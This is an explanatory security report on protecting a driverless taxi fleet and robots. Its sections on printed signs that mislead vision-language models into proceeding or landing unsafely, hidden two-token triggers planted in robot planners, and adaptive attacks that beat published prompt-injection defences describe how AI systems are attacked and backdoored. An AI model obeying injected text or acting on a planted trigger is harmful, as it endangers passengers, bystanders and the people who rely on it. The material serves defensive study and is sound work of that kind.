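With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a vehicle can stop within 20 clear metres if it is travelling at no more than about 49 km/h, and within 10 metres at no more than about 32 km/h. No sticker can raise these limits, because the calculation doesn't use the camera model. Engineers can also test a rule this short much more thoroughly than a model with millions of weights.

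The rule slows taxis in dense traffic, where another car may often be close ahead. It also depends on the radar, which an attacker can deceive separately, and it deals only with obstacles in the car's path. A taxi that misses a stop sign could obey the rule and still drive in front of a lorry from a side street, so the company also needs the map of signs.

### The Lancaster scoring scheme

*Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) proposes a common scale for comparing defences. The Lancaster University review covers 237 papers, 115 of them mainly about defences. Its scale scores a defence on whether it works in real time, how well it adapts to new threats, how easily people can interpret it, and how efficiently it uses resources. The review applies the scale to 30 defences, half from general computer vision and half designed for autonomous systems.

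The scheme is useful for ruling out defences. Randomised smoothing with 1,000 copies of each image, for example, would presumably score badly on real-time use, however good its mathematics. But none of the four scores separately measures how much accuracy a defence loses in normal driving. Lost accuracy was a drawback of both compression and adversarial training in the maritime work. A buyer would also want to know that loss and the success rate of the strongest known attack.

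### Instructions hidden in signs

Some newer robots use language models to decide what to do. Many of these models can read text in pictures, which gives an attacker an easy way to influence them. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed a small robotic vehicle behind another that blocked its way, so that the right decision was to stop, and then added a printed sign with a message such as "proceed onward". On photographs taken in different positions and lighting, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrongly decided to proceed 4 per cent of the time without the sign, 88 per cent with the sign on the vehicle ahead, and 93 per cent with the sign beside that vehicle. The corresponding figures for InternVL, an open model, were 17, 54 and 42 per cent.

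GPT-4o's written reasoning included the possibility that the vehicle would collide with something, but then gave the sign as a reason to think it was safe to move. In a separate simulation, a drone making an emergency landing always chose the clearer of two roofs, but with a "safe to land" sign on the cluttered roof, it chose that one in 92 per cent of runs.

The signs took some work to design. In another drone-landing test with GPT, signs with well-chosen words in plain black and white succeeded 26 per cent of the time, and adjusting their appearance raised this to 73 per cent. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked on a driving system, so bystanders may not understand them. The models tested were general-purpose ones without special training for driving, and newer ones may resist such signs better.

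Evidence from real machines is still limited. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists several prompt-injection attacks that researchers have tried only in simulation. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tested robots that work in teams, but gave the hostile text directly to the language model instead of having a camera read it. The paper treats its success rates as an upper bound because a real camera would misread some of the text.

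Removing all text from the images would stop these attacks, but a driverless taxi needs to read a road worker's sign. The taxi also can't check the identity of everyone who gives it directions, because, as Burbano and colleagues point out, such checks work only within a fixed group of people, such as a household. They conclude that a robot has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate for its situation, which is harder than finding suspicious words.

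### Planted triggers in robot planners

In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) planted hidden triggers in language models that plan household tasks for robots. They poisoned a tenth of the training data for a small add-on that adapts the main model to a particular job, and left the main model itself unchanged. When a request contained a trigger such as the invented word "herical", the planner produced a harmful plan instead of the one the user wanted.

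The attack succeeded between 97 and 100 per cent of the time across seven models, each with two triggers. Without a trigger, the planners gave safe plans at least 99.4 per cent of the time, so someone testing them with ordinary requests would have seen nothing unusual. Finding a trigger by trial and error would be slow, because each was two tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion such pairs. In a laboratory demonstration, a real robot arm asked to serve an apple went on to pick up a toy knife and cut a toy hand.

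The attacker needs access to the training process or its data, and must then get the trigger word into a request. This is easier for a dishonest supplier than for a vandal. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, warns that many robotics companies use models trained by someone else (quoted in Van Wonderen, 2026, *How AI can hijack robots to attack users*). A company can reduce the risk by recording where its training data and add-ons come from, limiting who can change them, and retraining from a trusted copy if it finds a problem. This adds work and may rule out cheap components of unknown origin.

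The same group has built PROTEA, which uses a language model to check each step of a robot's plan and tracks how the surroundings change. This could catch a harmful plan whatever caused it. But the checker is a language model too, so the company would want to know whether an attacker could also mislead it.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Catching nearly every attack may not be enough when an attacker can keep trying. Suppose the taxi company uses a software agent to answer passengers' messages, and a filter catches 99 per cent of hidden instructions. If someone sends 500 hostile messages and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3 per cent.

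The company can make a successful attack less valuable by limiting the agent's permissions. For example, it could let the agent look up only the booking of the passenger who wrote, refund at most $20 per message, and request a safe stop only for that passenger's car. Ordinary software outside the language model would enforce these limits, so no wording in a message could change them. Even if all 500 messages worked, the refunds would total at most $10,000, and a daily cap could reduce that. If the agent could send commands to the whole fleet, one successful message might cause the loss of the 6,000 car-hours estimated earlier.

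The same idea applies to robots. A kitchen robot could have a separate controller that prevents it from moving a knife when a hand is within reach, regardless of the plan. This would stop a harmful plan whether it came from a planted trigger, a sign on the wall or an ordinary error.

Restricting an agent's permissions has drawbacks too. The agent will have to pass some legitimate requests to staff, and staff who approve hundreds of routine requests a day may stop reading them. An attacker can also misuse actions that the agent is allowed to take. If the agent can both read customers' records and send email, for instance, it can leak the records without exceeding its permissions. The company would need to separate those two abilities or restrict where the email can go.

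In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), experts from industry, government and civil society ranked permission frameworks for AI agents as the third most important priority for AI security. The report discloses that one of its authors co-founded a company that makes monitoring tools for agents and could benefit from this recommendation. Computer security has long relied on least privilege for programs of every kind, so the argument for permissions doesn't depend on the ranking.

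### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A defence can look excellent if testers use only old attacks. Real attackers adapt, so testers have to adapt too, which is called adaptive testing.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences for language models, some meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop users from obtaining harmful answers. They used programs that proposed an attack, scored the result, kept the most promising attempts and tried again. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of them.

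Two of the defences were meant to keep the model focused on the user's request. One marked which text to trust, and the other repeated the request after the untrusted text. Success rates were as low as 1 per cent with a fixed set of attacks, but an adaptive search raised them above 95 per cent. One successful attack presented the hostile task as a step the model had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, so reminding the model of the user's request did not help.

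Physical attacks show the same effect. Xie and colleagues tested their umbrella against PercepGuard, a detector that looks for tracking boxes that move unnaturally. PercepGuard caught 60.7 per cent of the original attacks, but only 2.8 per cent after they redesigned the pattern to keep the box's movement natural. The new pattern was almost as effective against the drone. A second detector caught 52 per cent of the redesigned attacks, but it also flagged 66 per cent of ordinary umbrellas.

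Some defences have not yet been tested against attackers who know about them. One is the detector described in *AD²* (2026), which looks for attacks that disturb a car's camera with sound or electromagnetic waves. It worked well in simulation against attackers who were unaware of it. *AD²* makes a plausible but untested argument that evading the detector would take very precise signals, which background noise would make difficult.

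Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power to find out whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. The taxi company mainly wants to stop vandals and criminals, so a defence that takes an expert a month to beat could still be worth buying. But the expert may publish the pattern, and then a vandal needs only a printer. The company should therefore give its testers the full design and a realistic budget, and have a plan for replacing the model quickly when a working attack becomes public.

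## Securing the networks, control centres and data centres behind the machine

Quickly replacing a model that has been fooled requires a working update server, a mobile network and staff who can approve the release. A driverless fleet relies on many services like these, and the taxi company owns only some of them. Each service needs a control that makes it harder to attack and a fallback that keeps people safe when it fails for any reason.

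| Service | Main control | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Customer accounts | Narrow limits on what an account can do to a car | Staff handle bookings by phone; cars finish their trips |
| Update servers | Two people approve each release, and a few cars get it first | Cars keep their current software, or leave service if it has a dangerous flaw |
| Remote assistance | Physical login keys for staff, and a cap on how many cars one person can command | The car solves the problem on board or parks out of traffic |
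| Mobile network | Encryption and authentication of everything sent over it | A second operator, then the car's own computers |
| Certificates for vehicle messages | Short lifetimes, and withdrawal from hacked devices | Cars ignore the messages and use their sensors |
| Maps | Signed files, and checks on every deletion | The last good map, at lower speed where the sensors disagree with it |
| Power | Batteries and generators at depots and the control centre | Cars park before their own batteries run low |
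| Cloud computing | Separate administrator accounts for separate systems | A small local system that can find the cars, talk to passengers and order safe stops |

A fallback is worth little if it fails together with the service it replaces. Contracts with two mobile operators give no extra protection in a power cut if both operators' masts run on the same supply. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, point out that some of these dependencies are circular, because AI needs power, water and telecommunications, while power grids and communications networks increasingly use AI. The taxi company can look for shared points of failure by listing, for each supplier, building and power line, everything that would stop if it failed.

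### Update servers and maps

Signing an update doesn't help if malicious code enters the file before staff sign it. The company can ask the carmaker to build every release on two separately managed systems, which should produce identical files from the same source code. If the files' hashes differ, staff don't sign the release. An attacker then has to compromise both systems in the same way, or get malicious code past the people who review the source.

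The map needs similar care, because the company relies on it to make cars stop even where a stop sign has been defaced. Anyone who could delete a sign from the map would remove that protection from all 1,000 cars. To prevent this, the server could accept a deletion only after several cars have reported the change on different trips and a member of staff has checked the pictures. Until then, some cars would stop where a sign has been taken down, which is a nuisance but much safer than driving past a sign that is still there.

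### The default password

In November 2026 the security researchers Shubham Shah and Sam Curry disclosed that they could take over customer accounts at two car brands. The Hacker News' *Default 'admin:admin' Server Password Helps Researchers Hack Two Automakers* (2026) explains that both brands' phone apps signed customers in through ForgeRock, a commercial identity platform. An administrator console on the servers still had its default login, with "admin" as both username and password. A filter was supposed to block access to the console from the open internet, but the researchers got past it because the filter and the server interpreted the same web address differently.

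They reached the customer records from the console, changed the email address and password on an account, and signed in through the normal app with the same access as the owner. They then unlocked a test car and started its engine while its owner stood beside it. They ran the full attack only on their own cars and those of consenting owners, in the United States in February 2026. The operators fixed both systems about two hours after hearing of the problem. Shah found another route into the brands' Australian systems, using administrator credentials left in the app's code. Neither researcher's report establishes whether anyone else had used these routes.

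Secure boot and message authentication in the car would not have helped, because the car received a genuine command from its maker's service. ForgeRock's guide already told operators to remove or protect the console, so the cheapest defence was to follow those instructions and scan regularly for default passwords. A stronger defence would keep the secret that authorises vehicle commands on the owner's phone, so that a new password alone couldn't open the car, but owners who lost their phones would take longer to recover access.

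The taxi company can restrict a passenger's account to unlocking the booked car at the pick-up point. Staff logins are harder to steal if they require a physical security key, and the 20-car limit suggested earlier still applies to a stolen login.

### San Francisco, December 2025

Two driverless fleets have halted in ways an attacker might want to imitate, though nobody has shown that either stoppage was an attack.

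On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first send a request to remote-assistance staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. The cars handled 7,000 dark signals successfully, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). But Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that requests began to rise far above their usual volume at about 5 p.m. Some cars stood waiting at junctions, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

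Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of needing outside help. In more than 96 per cent of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops for ordinary traffic. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car. It also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to count stops rather than cars.

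Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, but Waymo, in its filing, attributes the delays to the number of requests.

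The overload spread to Waymo's hotline for first responders, which was supposed to deal with its effects. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which gives the city's side, reports that emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One stopped taxi delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. The city recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but it acknowledges that it can't fully separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut.

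Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars, while the city documented at least four. At a hearing in March, Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's Department of Emergency Management, said emergency staff were "becoming a default roadside assistance for these vehicles", which she did not think was tenable (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). SFCTA reports that Waymo's representatives agreed that responders should concentrate on emergencies, but declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars.

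### How a remote-assistance queue grows

That ratio matters because a queue of waiting cars can build up suddenly. Suppose a blackout covers the area where 300 of the company's 1,000 taxis are driving. Each car needs a confirmation after every five minutes of driving, and ten staff each take a minute to answer a request. Together they answer ten requests a minute, so each car gets one answer every 30 minutes and stands still for 25 of them.

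The company would need 60 staff for this one district to avoid the queue by hiring. If the cars could handle nine junctions out of ten without asking, they would send six requests a minute and the existing ten people could cope. Waymo made a similar change and can now mark an area as blacked out, which reduces requests. It also gets an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly rise.

Fewer requests also leave less for an attacker to exploit, since anything that confuses many cars at once could overload the staff. The emergency services' hotline should have dedicated staff, because the emergency services will need it most when all the other staff are busy.

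### Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. In a video cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected. The doors opened, but some passengers hesitated to step into heavy traffic, and local media reported waits of nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries. Smy's *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage* cites a report that links at least three road accidents to the stoppage.

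Police called the cause of the Apollo Go outage in Wuhan a "system failure", and the details are still not public. One passenger heard an automated message about a "network issue", according to Jiemian News' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suspected that a cloud communication or software fault had triggered the safe stop. A column on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says the cars lost contact with the cloud, but no official has confirmed this. In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause or its repairs.

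If the cars did lose contact, each may have stopped as designed, but the design was wrong for 100 cars stopping at once. Tech Brew reports that some halted in the fast lane with traffic passing on both sides. An attacker could try to cut the same link by jamming the mobile network or breaking into the cloud service.

The taxi company therefore shouldn't let a lost connection stop a car in its lane. Its control centre could assign each car a different parking place and update the assignments every few minutes. A car that lost contact would drive to its parking place using its own computers, and could travel up to 5 kilometres in ten minutes at 30 km/h. But staff couldn't stop the car by radio during the drive, even if it had a dangerous fault, so the second onboard computer described earlier would still have to be able to stop it.

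### What regulators did

China stopped issuing new autonomous vehicle permits in April, which prevented companies from adding cars to their fleets, starting pilot projects or entering new cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*, which cites Bloomberg News. An industry-wide safety review ended in late June, and permits gradually resumed (The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026)). Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service after the stoppage. FintecDaily found that it was accepting passengers again in some outer districts from August.

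China also has a new mandatory safety standard for automated driving, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. It requires automated driving systems to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver, according to The Standard's *China issues mandatory safety requirements for autonomous vehicles*. TechNode reports that the final text covers remote assistance. The draft submitted for approval in June required a car to rely on its onboard systems when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, according to the 凤凰网 column.

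Gioino writes that the United States still had no federal law on autonomous vehicle safety in May 2026. A California regulator began looking into the San Francisco stoppage within days (Republic World's *California Examines Incidents of Stalled Waymo Robotaxis After San Francisco Power Outage* (2025)). San Francisco has asked the state to require operators to write emergency plans, consult local agencies on them, test them in joint exercises and disclose where and for how long their cars stop. It wants the requirements to increase with fleet size. Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues to address in the current rulemaking.

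The city's request seems reasonable even though the cause was a power cut. Emergency services need a way past a stopped car before anyone knows whether a fire, a software fault or an attacker stopped it.

### Driving from the cloud

Some researchers have proposed moving more of the driving to remote servers, which can run larger models than a car can. In *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (April 2026), Al Islam and El-Wakeel tested this arrangement on a small robot car. The car sent camera images to a server, which detected objects and sent back speed and steering commands.

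The researchers interfered with the connection while the car drove round a track with three stop signs. With a delay of 100 milliseconds it stopped at all three, but with 150 milliseconds it missed them all. When the network lost 2 or 5 per cent of the data packets, the car stopped only at the first sign. (At 0.5 per cent, the paper's text and its table disagree about whether it missed one.)

In separate tests, an attacker inside the server made tiny changes to the images. The share of detections that were correct fell from 73 to 22 per cent, and the share of real objects the model found fell from 68 to 15 per cent. The attacker in these tests had full knowledge of the model and could edit every image. Someone with that much access could probably send false steering commands directly.

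The results come from a toy-sized car and list only one outcome for each sign, so the 150-millisecond threshold won't apply to a real taxi. But a taxi at 60 km/h travels 2.5 metres in that time, and the delay on its mobile connection can vary by more than 150 milliseconds from one street to the next. The company should keep braking, steering and obstacle detection in the car, and use the cloud for advice that can arrive late without causing harm.

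### Certificates for vehicle messages

Some cars and roadside units broadcast short warnings, such as "braking hard" or "this light is about to turn red". Each message carries a signature and a certificate, which is a statement from a trusted authority that the signing key belongs to an approved device. Cars switch between many short-lived certificates so that eavesdroppers can't easily follow one car. If a device misbehaves, the authority stops renewing its certificates and circulates a list of certificates for other cars to reject.

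The authority has to decide how far ahead to issue certificates. A car with a month's supply can keep sending messages through a long outage, but a thief who removes its radio unit may be able to use the unit for just as long. China has approved a recommended standard for managing these certificates, to take effect on 1 February 2027, according to Newly Possible's *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

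A hacked car can send a message with a valid certificate about a crash that never happened. The taxis should therefore use such messages only as a reason to slow down or look more carefully. A message that a junction is clear should never replace a check by the taxi's own sensors.

### Protecting models and data centres

The models in a taxi come from a data centre, where an intruder could steal them or tamper with them. The most valuable target is usually the weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's knowledge or safeguards. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) set out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

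| Level | Attackers | Rough scale of the attack | Estimated time to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Days of work, up to $1,000 | – |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weeks, up to $10,000 | – |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people for months, up to $1 million | About one year |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million | Two to three years |
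| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion | At least five years, with government help |

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted a first set of requirements for the top level, SL5, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, dated March 2026 and released in May. They belong to a non-profit task force that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

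It puts the developer's most sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. Inside that network, the weights stay in even more isolated enclaves, each within a single building, where computers run only approved, signed code. Links between sites pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. Critical operations need two people.

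A physical limit on outgoing data protects the weights even if the other defences fail. A model with a trillion weights, stored in two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Copying it through a connection limited to 1 megabyte a second would take 23 days, which gives staff time to notice. The limit also obstructs legitimate work. Developers who train one model at several sites need to move large amounts of data between those sites, and under the draft they would have to carry it on encrypted drives.

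Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect data poisoned by a skilled attacker. They also doubt that current AI chips meet the requirements, and new security features take years to develop. The later section on public-private partnerships discusses how to pay for SL5.

The taxi company doesn't need SL5 for its control centre, which has to stay connected to the cars. SL3 is closer to the company's aim of stopping vandals and most criminals. Secrecy also protects its driving model less than it would protect a model that never leaves a data centre, because every taxi carries a copy, which an attacker could extract from a scrapped car. The company should worry more about tampering, and it can cheaply adopt a few SL5 measures, such as keeping the computer that signs releases disconnected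 from all networks and requiring two people to use it.

### Limits on suppliers

A supplier can put a weakness into a car before the taxi company sees it. In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce issued a rule against new passenger cars whose software for automated driving or for connecting to outside networks comes from companies linked to China or Russia. The software ban starts with model year 2027, and a ban on the corresponding communications hardware with model year 2030. Carmakers have to trace where these components come from and declare that they comply.

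Software that existed before 17 March 2026 is exempt, provided that no company with such links maintains or changes it afterwards. This avoids some expensive replacements, but it can also create a security problem, because if the original developer is barred from repairing the software, someone else has to understand it well enough to do so.

The rule addresses the risk that a foreign government could order a supplier to plant or exploit a weakness. It does not protect against ordinary mistakes such as the Jeep's open port or the default password. It could also leave carmakers with fewer suppliers, so one flaw might affect more fleets. Whatever the country of origin, the taxi company should ask for a list of every software component in its cars, so that staff can find the affected cars in minutes when someone publishes a flaw in a component.

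### Replacing encryption in machines that last

Cars can stay in use longer than their original encryption stays secure. Most digital signatures in use today, including those on many software updates, rely on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. The US standards agency NIST has published replacements, chiefly ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both rely on problems involving lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

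NIST chose its new lattice-based cryptography standards after a public process lasting several years, in which outside cryptographers tried to break the candidates. Waiting for a large quantum computer before switching would be risky, because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. But the security of the new standards depends on certain lattice problems being hard even for a quantum computer, which nobody has proved.

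The taxi company can't safely assume that one replacement will last for the life of its cars. It should buy cars whose cryptography can be changed more than once, starting with the signatures on software, since a forged update could reach the whole fleet. During the change, each car can require both an old and a new signature, so an attacker has to break both. The hardest part to change is the public key fixed in the chip that starts secure boot. NIST has also standardised SLH-DSA, a signature method that doesn't depend on lattices. Its signatures are large, but it suits secure boot because the chip has to check only one at start-up.

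Signature size is a bigger problem for messages between vehicles. A common signature today takes 64 bytes, while the smallest version of ML-DSA takes 2,420. If 100 cars within range each send ten messages a second, the signatures alone would grow from about 0.5 to 19 megabits a second, and a common type of vehicle radio carries about 6 megabits a second. Engineers will need a more compact signature, fewer messages or a faster radio, so vehicle messaging is likely to be one of the last parts of the system to change.

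## Testing the defences and keeping them working

The company's board, an insurer or the city can use the threat model to judge whether the taxis are secure enough. Attacks by vandals and most criminals should fail, and an attacker who does get in should reach only a few cars. Checking this takes several methods, because each one misses weaknesses that another can find.

### Design review and penetration tests

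In a design review, engineers who did not design the system trace each attack path through its diagrams and code. They can start before anyone builds a car, when a mistake costs little to correct. A reviewer of the Jeep might have asked why its gateway chip accepted unverified software. But a sound design can still be installed badly, as it was by the car brands that left a default password on their servers.

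In a penetration test, testers attack an agreed part of the real system for days or weeks, using tools an attacker might use, and report what they find. *CHECK penetration testing*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this to a health check. According to the security website Cybertzar, a well-planned test can give confidence that the tested parts have no common or publicly known flaws at the time of the test. The next software update could add a flaw, and a team hired to test only the phone app won't find flaws in the update server. *Penetration testing* (2016), a British government guide, also recommends exploratory testing to find flaws that more advanced attackers could use.

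### Red-team exercises

A red team gets a goal, such as stopping 100 taxis at once, and chooses how to achieve it. At the infrastructure level, some members might start with a supplier's login and try to reach the control centre. Others could buy a second-hand computer from the same model of car and look for secret keys in it. A third group could test the sensors and models with printed signs on a closed track, and with a jammer in a shielded hall, because using a jammer outdoors is illegal in most countries. The groups share what they learn, since real attacks cross levels. Any commands they send should go through a copy of the control centre to cars on the track, never to cars with passengers.

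If only a few managers know about the exercise, it also tests whether staff notice an attack. The company should record how long staff took to notice, how many cars the team reached and how long recovery took.

Gekker and colleagues warn that companies often give red teams too little time, forbid useful tactics or fail to fix what the teams find, which can create a false sense of security. They want written specifications for the team's size, budget, initial access and permitted methods. They also say no commercial service can fully imitate the most capable states, so a team playing that role should start with insider logins and full knowledge of the system, which the HACMS red team also had. Some of them work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, and they disclose that the company could profit from this advice.

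A failed attack is much weaker evidence about a system's security than a successful one, which proves that a route exists. In *Pwn2Own Tokyo 2026*, Bieri (2026) recalls that his company's attack on an Alpine car entertainment unit failed at a 2025 contest because of a small mistake in its own program. The team returned the next year and exploited a flaw in an Alpine unit.

### The security argument

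The company needs to combine these results, and it can do so in a security argument (often called a security case), a document that breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and ties each to evidence. For example, the company might claim that a criminal with one stolen staff login can't stop more than 20 cars.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The server refuses larger stops without a second approval | Tests from every type of staff account, repeated after each software release | A forgotten maintenance account |
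| One person can't give both approvals | Records of who holds each physical login key | Staff who lend each other their keys |
| Repeated small stops can't add up to a large one | A test that sends many small commands in a row | A limit that applies to each command separately |

The third claim is easy to overlook, but if the limit applies to each command separately, 50 commands that each stop 20 cars would stop the whole fleet.

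The argument can expose a missing test, but not an attack that nobody thought of. The people who write it also have a reason to look for favourable evidence. The company should therefore pay an outside reviewer to find flaws in the argument. It should also update the argument whenever the system changes.

### Pwn2Own Automotive

Researchers also test car equipment in public at Pwn2Own Automotive, a yearly contest in Tokyo where the Zero Day Initiative pays teams to break into products using flaws unknown to the maker (zero-days). The January 2026 contest had six categories, including Tesla cars, entertainment systems and chargers (SecurityWeek, *Over $3 Million in Prizes Offered at Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*). *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that teams demonstrated 76 new flaws in three days and won $1,047,000. The earlier figures below come from *Announcing Pwn2Own Automotive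 for 2025* (Childs, 2024) and *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025* (Zero Day Initiative).

| Contest | New flaws | Money paid | Average per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 49 | $1,323,750 | $27,000 |
| 2025 | 49 | $886,250 | $18,100 |
| 2026 | 76 | $1,047,000 | $13,800 |

Childs notes that the contest had a record 73 entries, so the increase in 2026 may have come from more people looking rather than from cars becoming less secure. Perhaps nobody tried the other targets, so the unclaimed prize money doesn't show that they were secure.

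The number of flaws found is also a poor guide to how many remain. Testers can estimate the rest by checking how often separate teams find the same flaw. Suppose two teams each find 20 flaws in the taxi, and 11 are the same. If every flaw is equally easy to find, the total is about 20 × 20 ÷ 11, or 36. The teams have found 29 different flaws, so about seven remain.

But some flaws are harder to find than others. The taxi could have 10 easy flaws that both teams always find, and 100 hard ones that each team has a 10 per cent chance of finding. On average, each team would still find 20 flaws, and 11 of them would be the same, but together the teams would miss 81 instead of seven.

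VicOne's *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026 Day 3* explains that a collision occurs when a team uses a flaw that another researcher has found or that was already known. Seven of the 13 successful attempts on the last day of the 2026 contest involved a collision. These collisions don't show that flaws were running out, since Bieri found that Alpine had fixed none of the flaws from earlier contests that let attackers run their own programs on its units. The organisers excluded Alpine's known flaws from the 2026 contest, so the total of 76 leaves out some that still worked.

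The company could check how good its testers are by planting 20 harmless flaws in a test copy of the software. If the testers find only 12, they are probably missing many real flaws too. A similar check tested Claude on 21 old bugs whose locations were known. Without hints, it found 11, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

### What practitioners say is missing

The December 2025 survey by Liao and colleagues suggests that many people who test driving systems do little security testing. Although 54 per cent of the 100 respondents had tested models with adversarial inputs, only 27 per cent had tested sensors. Of those who worked with vehicle messages, 36 per cent had evaluated the messages' cybersecurity, mostly in simulation.

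The researchers also asked some respondents what current tests lacked. Of the follow-up answers, 59 per cent mentioned too few rare and extreme driving situations, 51 per cent the gap between simulation and real roads, and 30 per cent a lack of comprehensive criteria. One respondent said a test of the whole system easily shows the outcome, but not which part went wrong. The professionals who advised on the survey agreed that companies use different security criteria, which makes their systems hard to compare.

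Attacks came up in 19 of the follow-up answers (26 per cent). One respondent thought security would get too little attention "maybe only until the accident happens". Sixteen of the 19 answers came from academics, and Liao and colleagues conclude that industry is less concerned about attacks. With so few answers, the evidence for this is weak, and the researchers acknowledge that people on confidential projects may be under-represented.

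### Receiving reports and ranking flaws

Outsiders will keep finding flaws after the taxis enter service, so the company should make it easy to report them. It can publish a contact address, promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, and agree with each one on a date for making the flaw public. Unitree paid Laflamme $6,700 for his work on the G1 robot. Hypershell, which makes powered exoskeletons, told the security firm IOActive (2026) that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions". When IOActive contacted six robot makers in 2017, four replied, and two of those promised fixes that never came.

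Refusing reports doesn't keep a flaw secret. In February 2024, the Zero Day Initiative told Alpine that its Halo9 entertainment unit did not properly check the signature on new software. The Initiative published the flaw 20 weeks later, when there was still no fix. According to its *(Pwn2Own) Alpine Halo9 Improper Verification of Cryptographic Signature Vulnerability* (2024), Alpine had assessed the risk under ISO/SAE 21434, classified it as "Sharing the Risk" and decided not to issue a patch.

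An attacker needed physical access to exploit that flaw, so Alpine may have considered the risk small. But a contract or insurance policy only moves the cost of an attack and leaves the flaw in the car. Before buying cars, the taxi company should ask its suppliers which risks they have decided to share or retain.

The company then has to rank the flaws it knows about. A flaw that lets someone stop every car from a distance should come before one that opens a single door from the pavement. The company should also ask whether anyone is already using the flaw and whether people could get hurt. Gekker and colleagues suggest fixing urgent flaws within two weeks and high-priority ones within four. They also want testers to repeat the attack afterwards to check that the fix works.

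AI is likely to add to this work. Claude found more than a hundred bugs in one component of Linux, a widely used operating system, and Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the maintainers are still patching them.

### A patch timetable for 1,000 taxis

Suppose a researcher reports a flaw that lets an attacker stop any of the taxis over the mobile network. The company treats it as urgent and follows this timetable.

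| Day | Work | Cars with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Staff reproduce the attack | 1,000 |
| 1 | The mobile operator blocks the route, if it can | 1,000, but harder to reach |
| 1–11 | The supplier writes a fix | 1,000 |
| 11–14 | Staff test the fix on a closed track, and the researcher repeats the attack | 1,000 |
| 14 | 20 cars get the update | 980 |
| 15 | 200 more cars get it | 780 |
| 17 | The other 780 cars get it | 0 |

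Releasing updates in stages guards against malicious code and also limits the damage from ordinary mistakes. In July 2024 a faulty configuration file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Australia's cybersecurity agency, ASD's ACSC (2024), cited that outage when it published the guide *Safe Software Deployment* (2024) with two US agencies. The agencies advise makers to put every change, including changes to configuration, through a series of testing phases.

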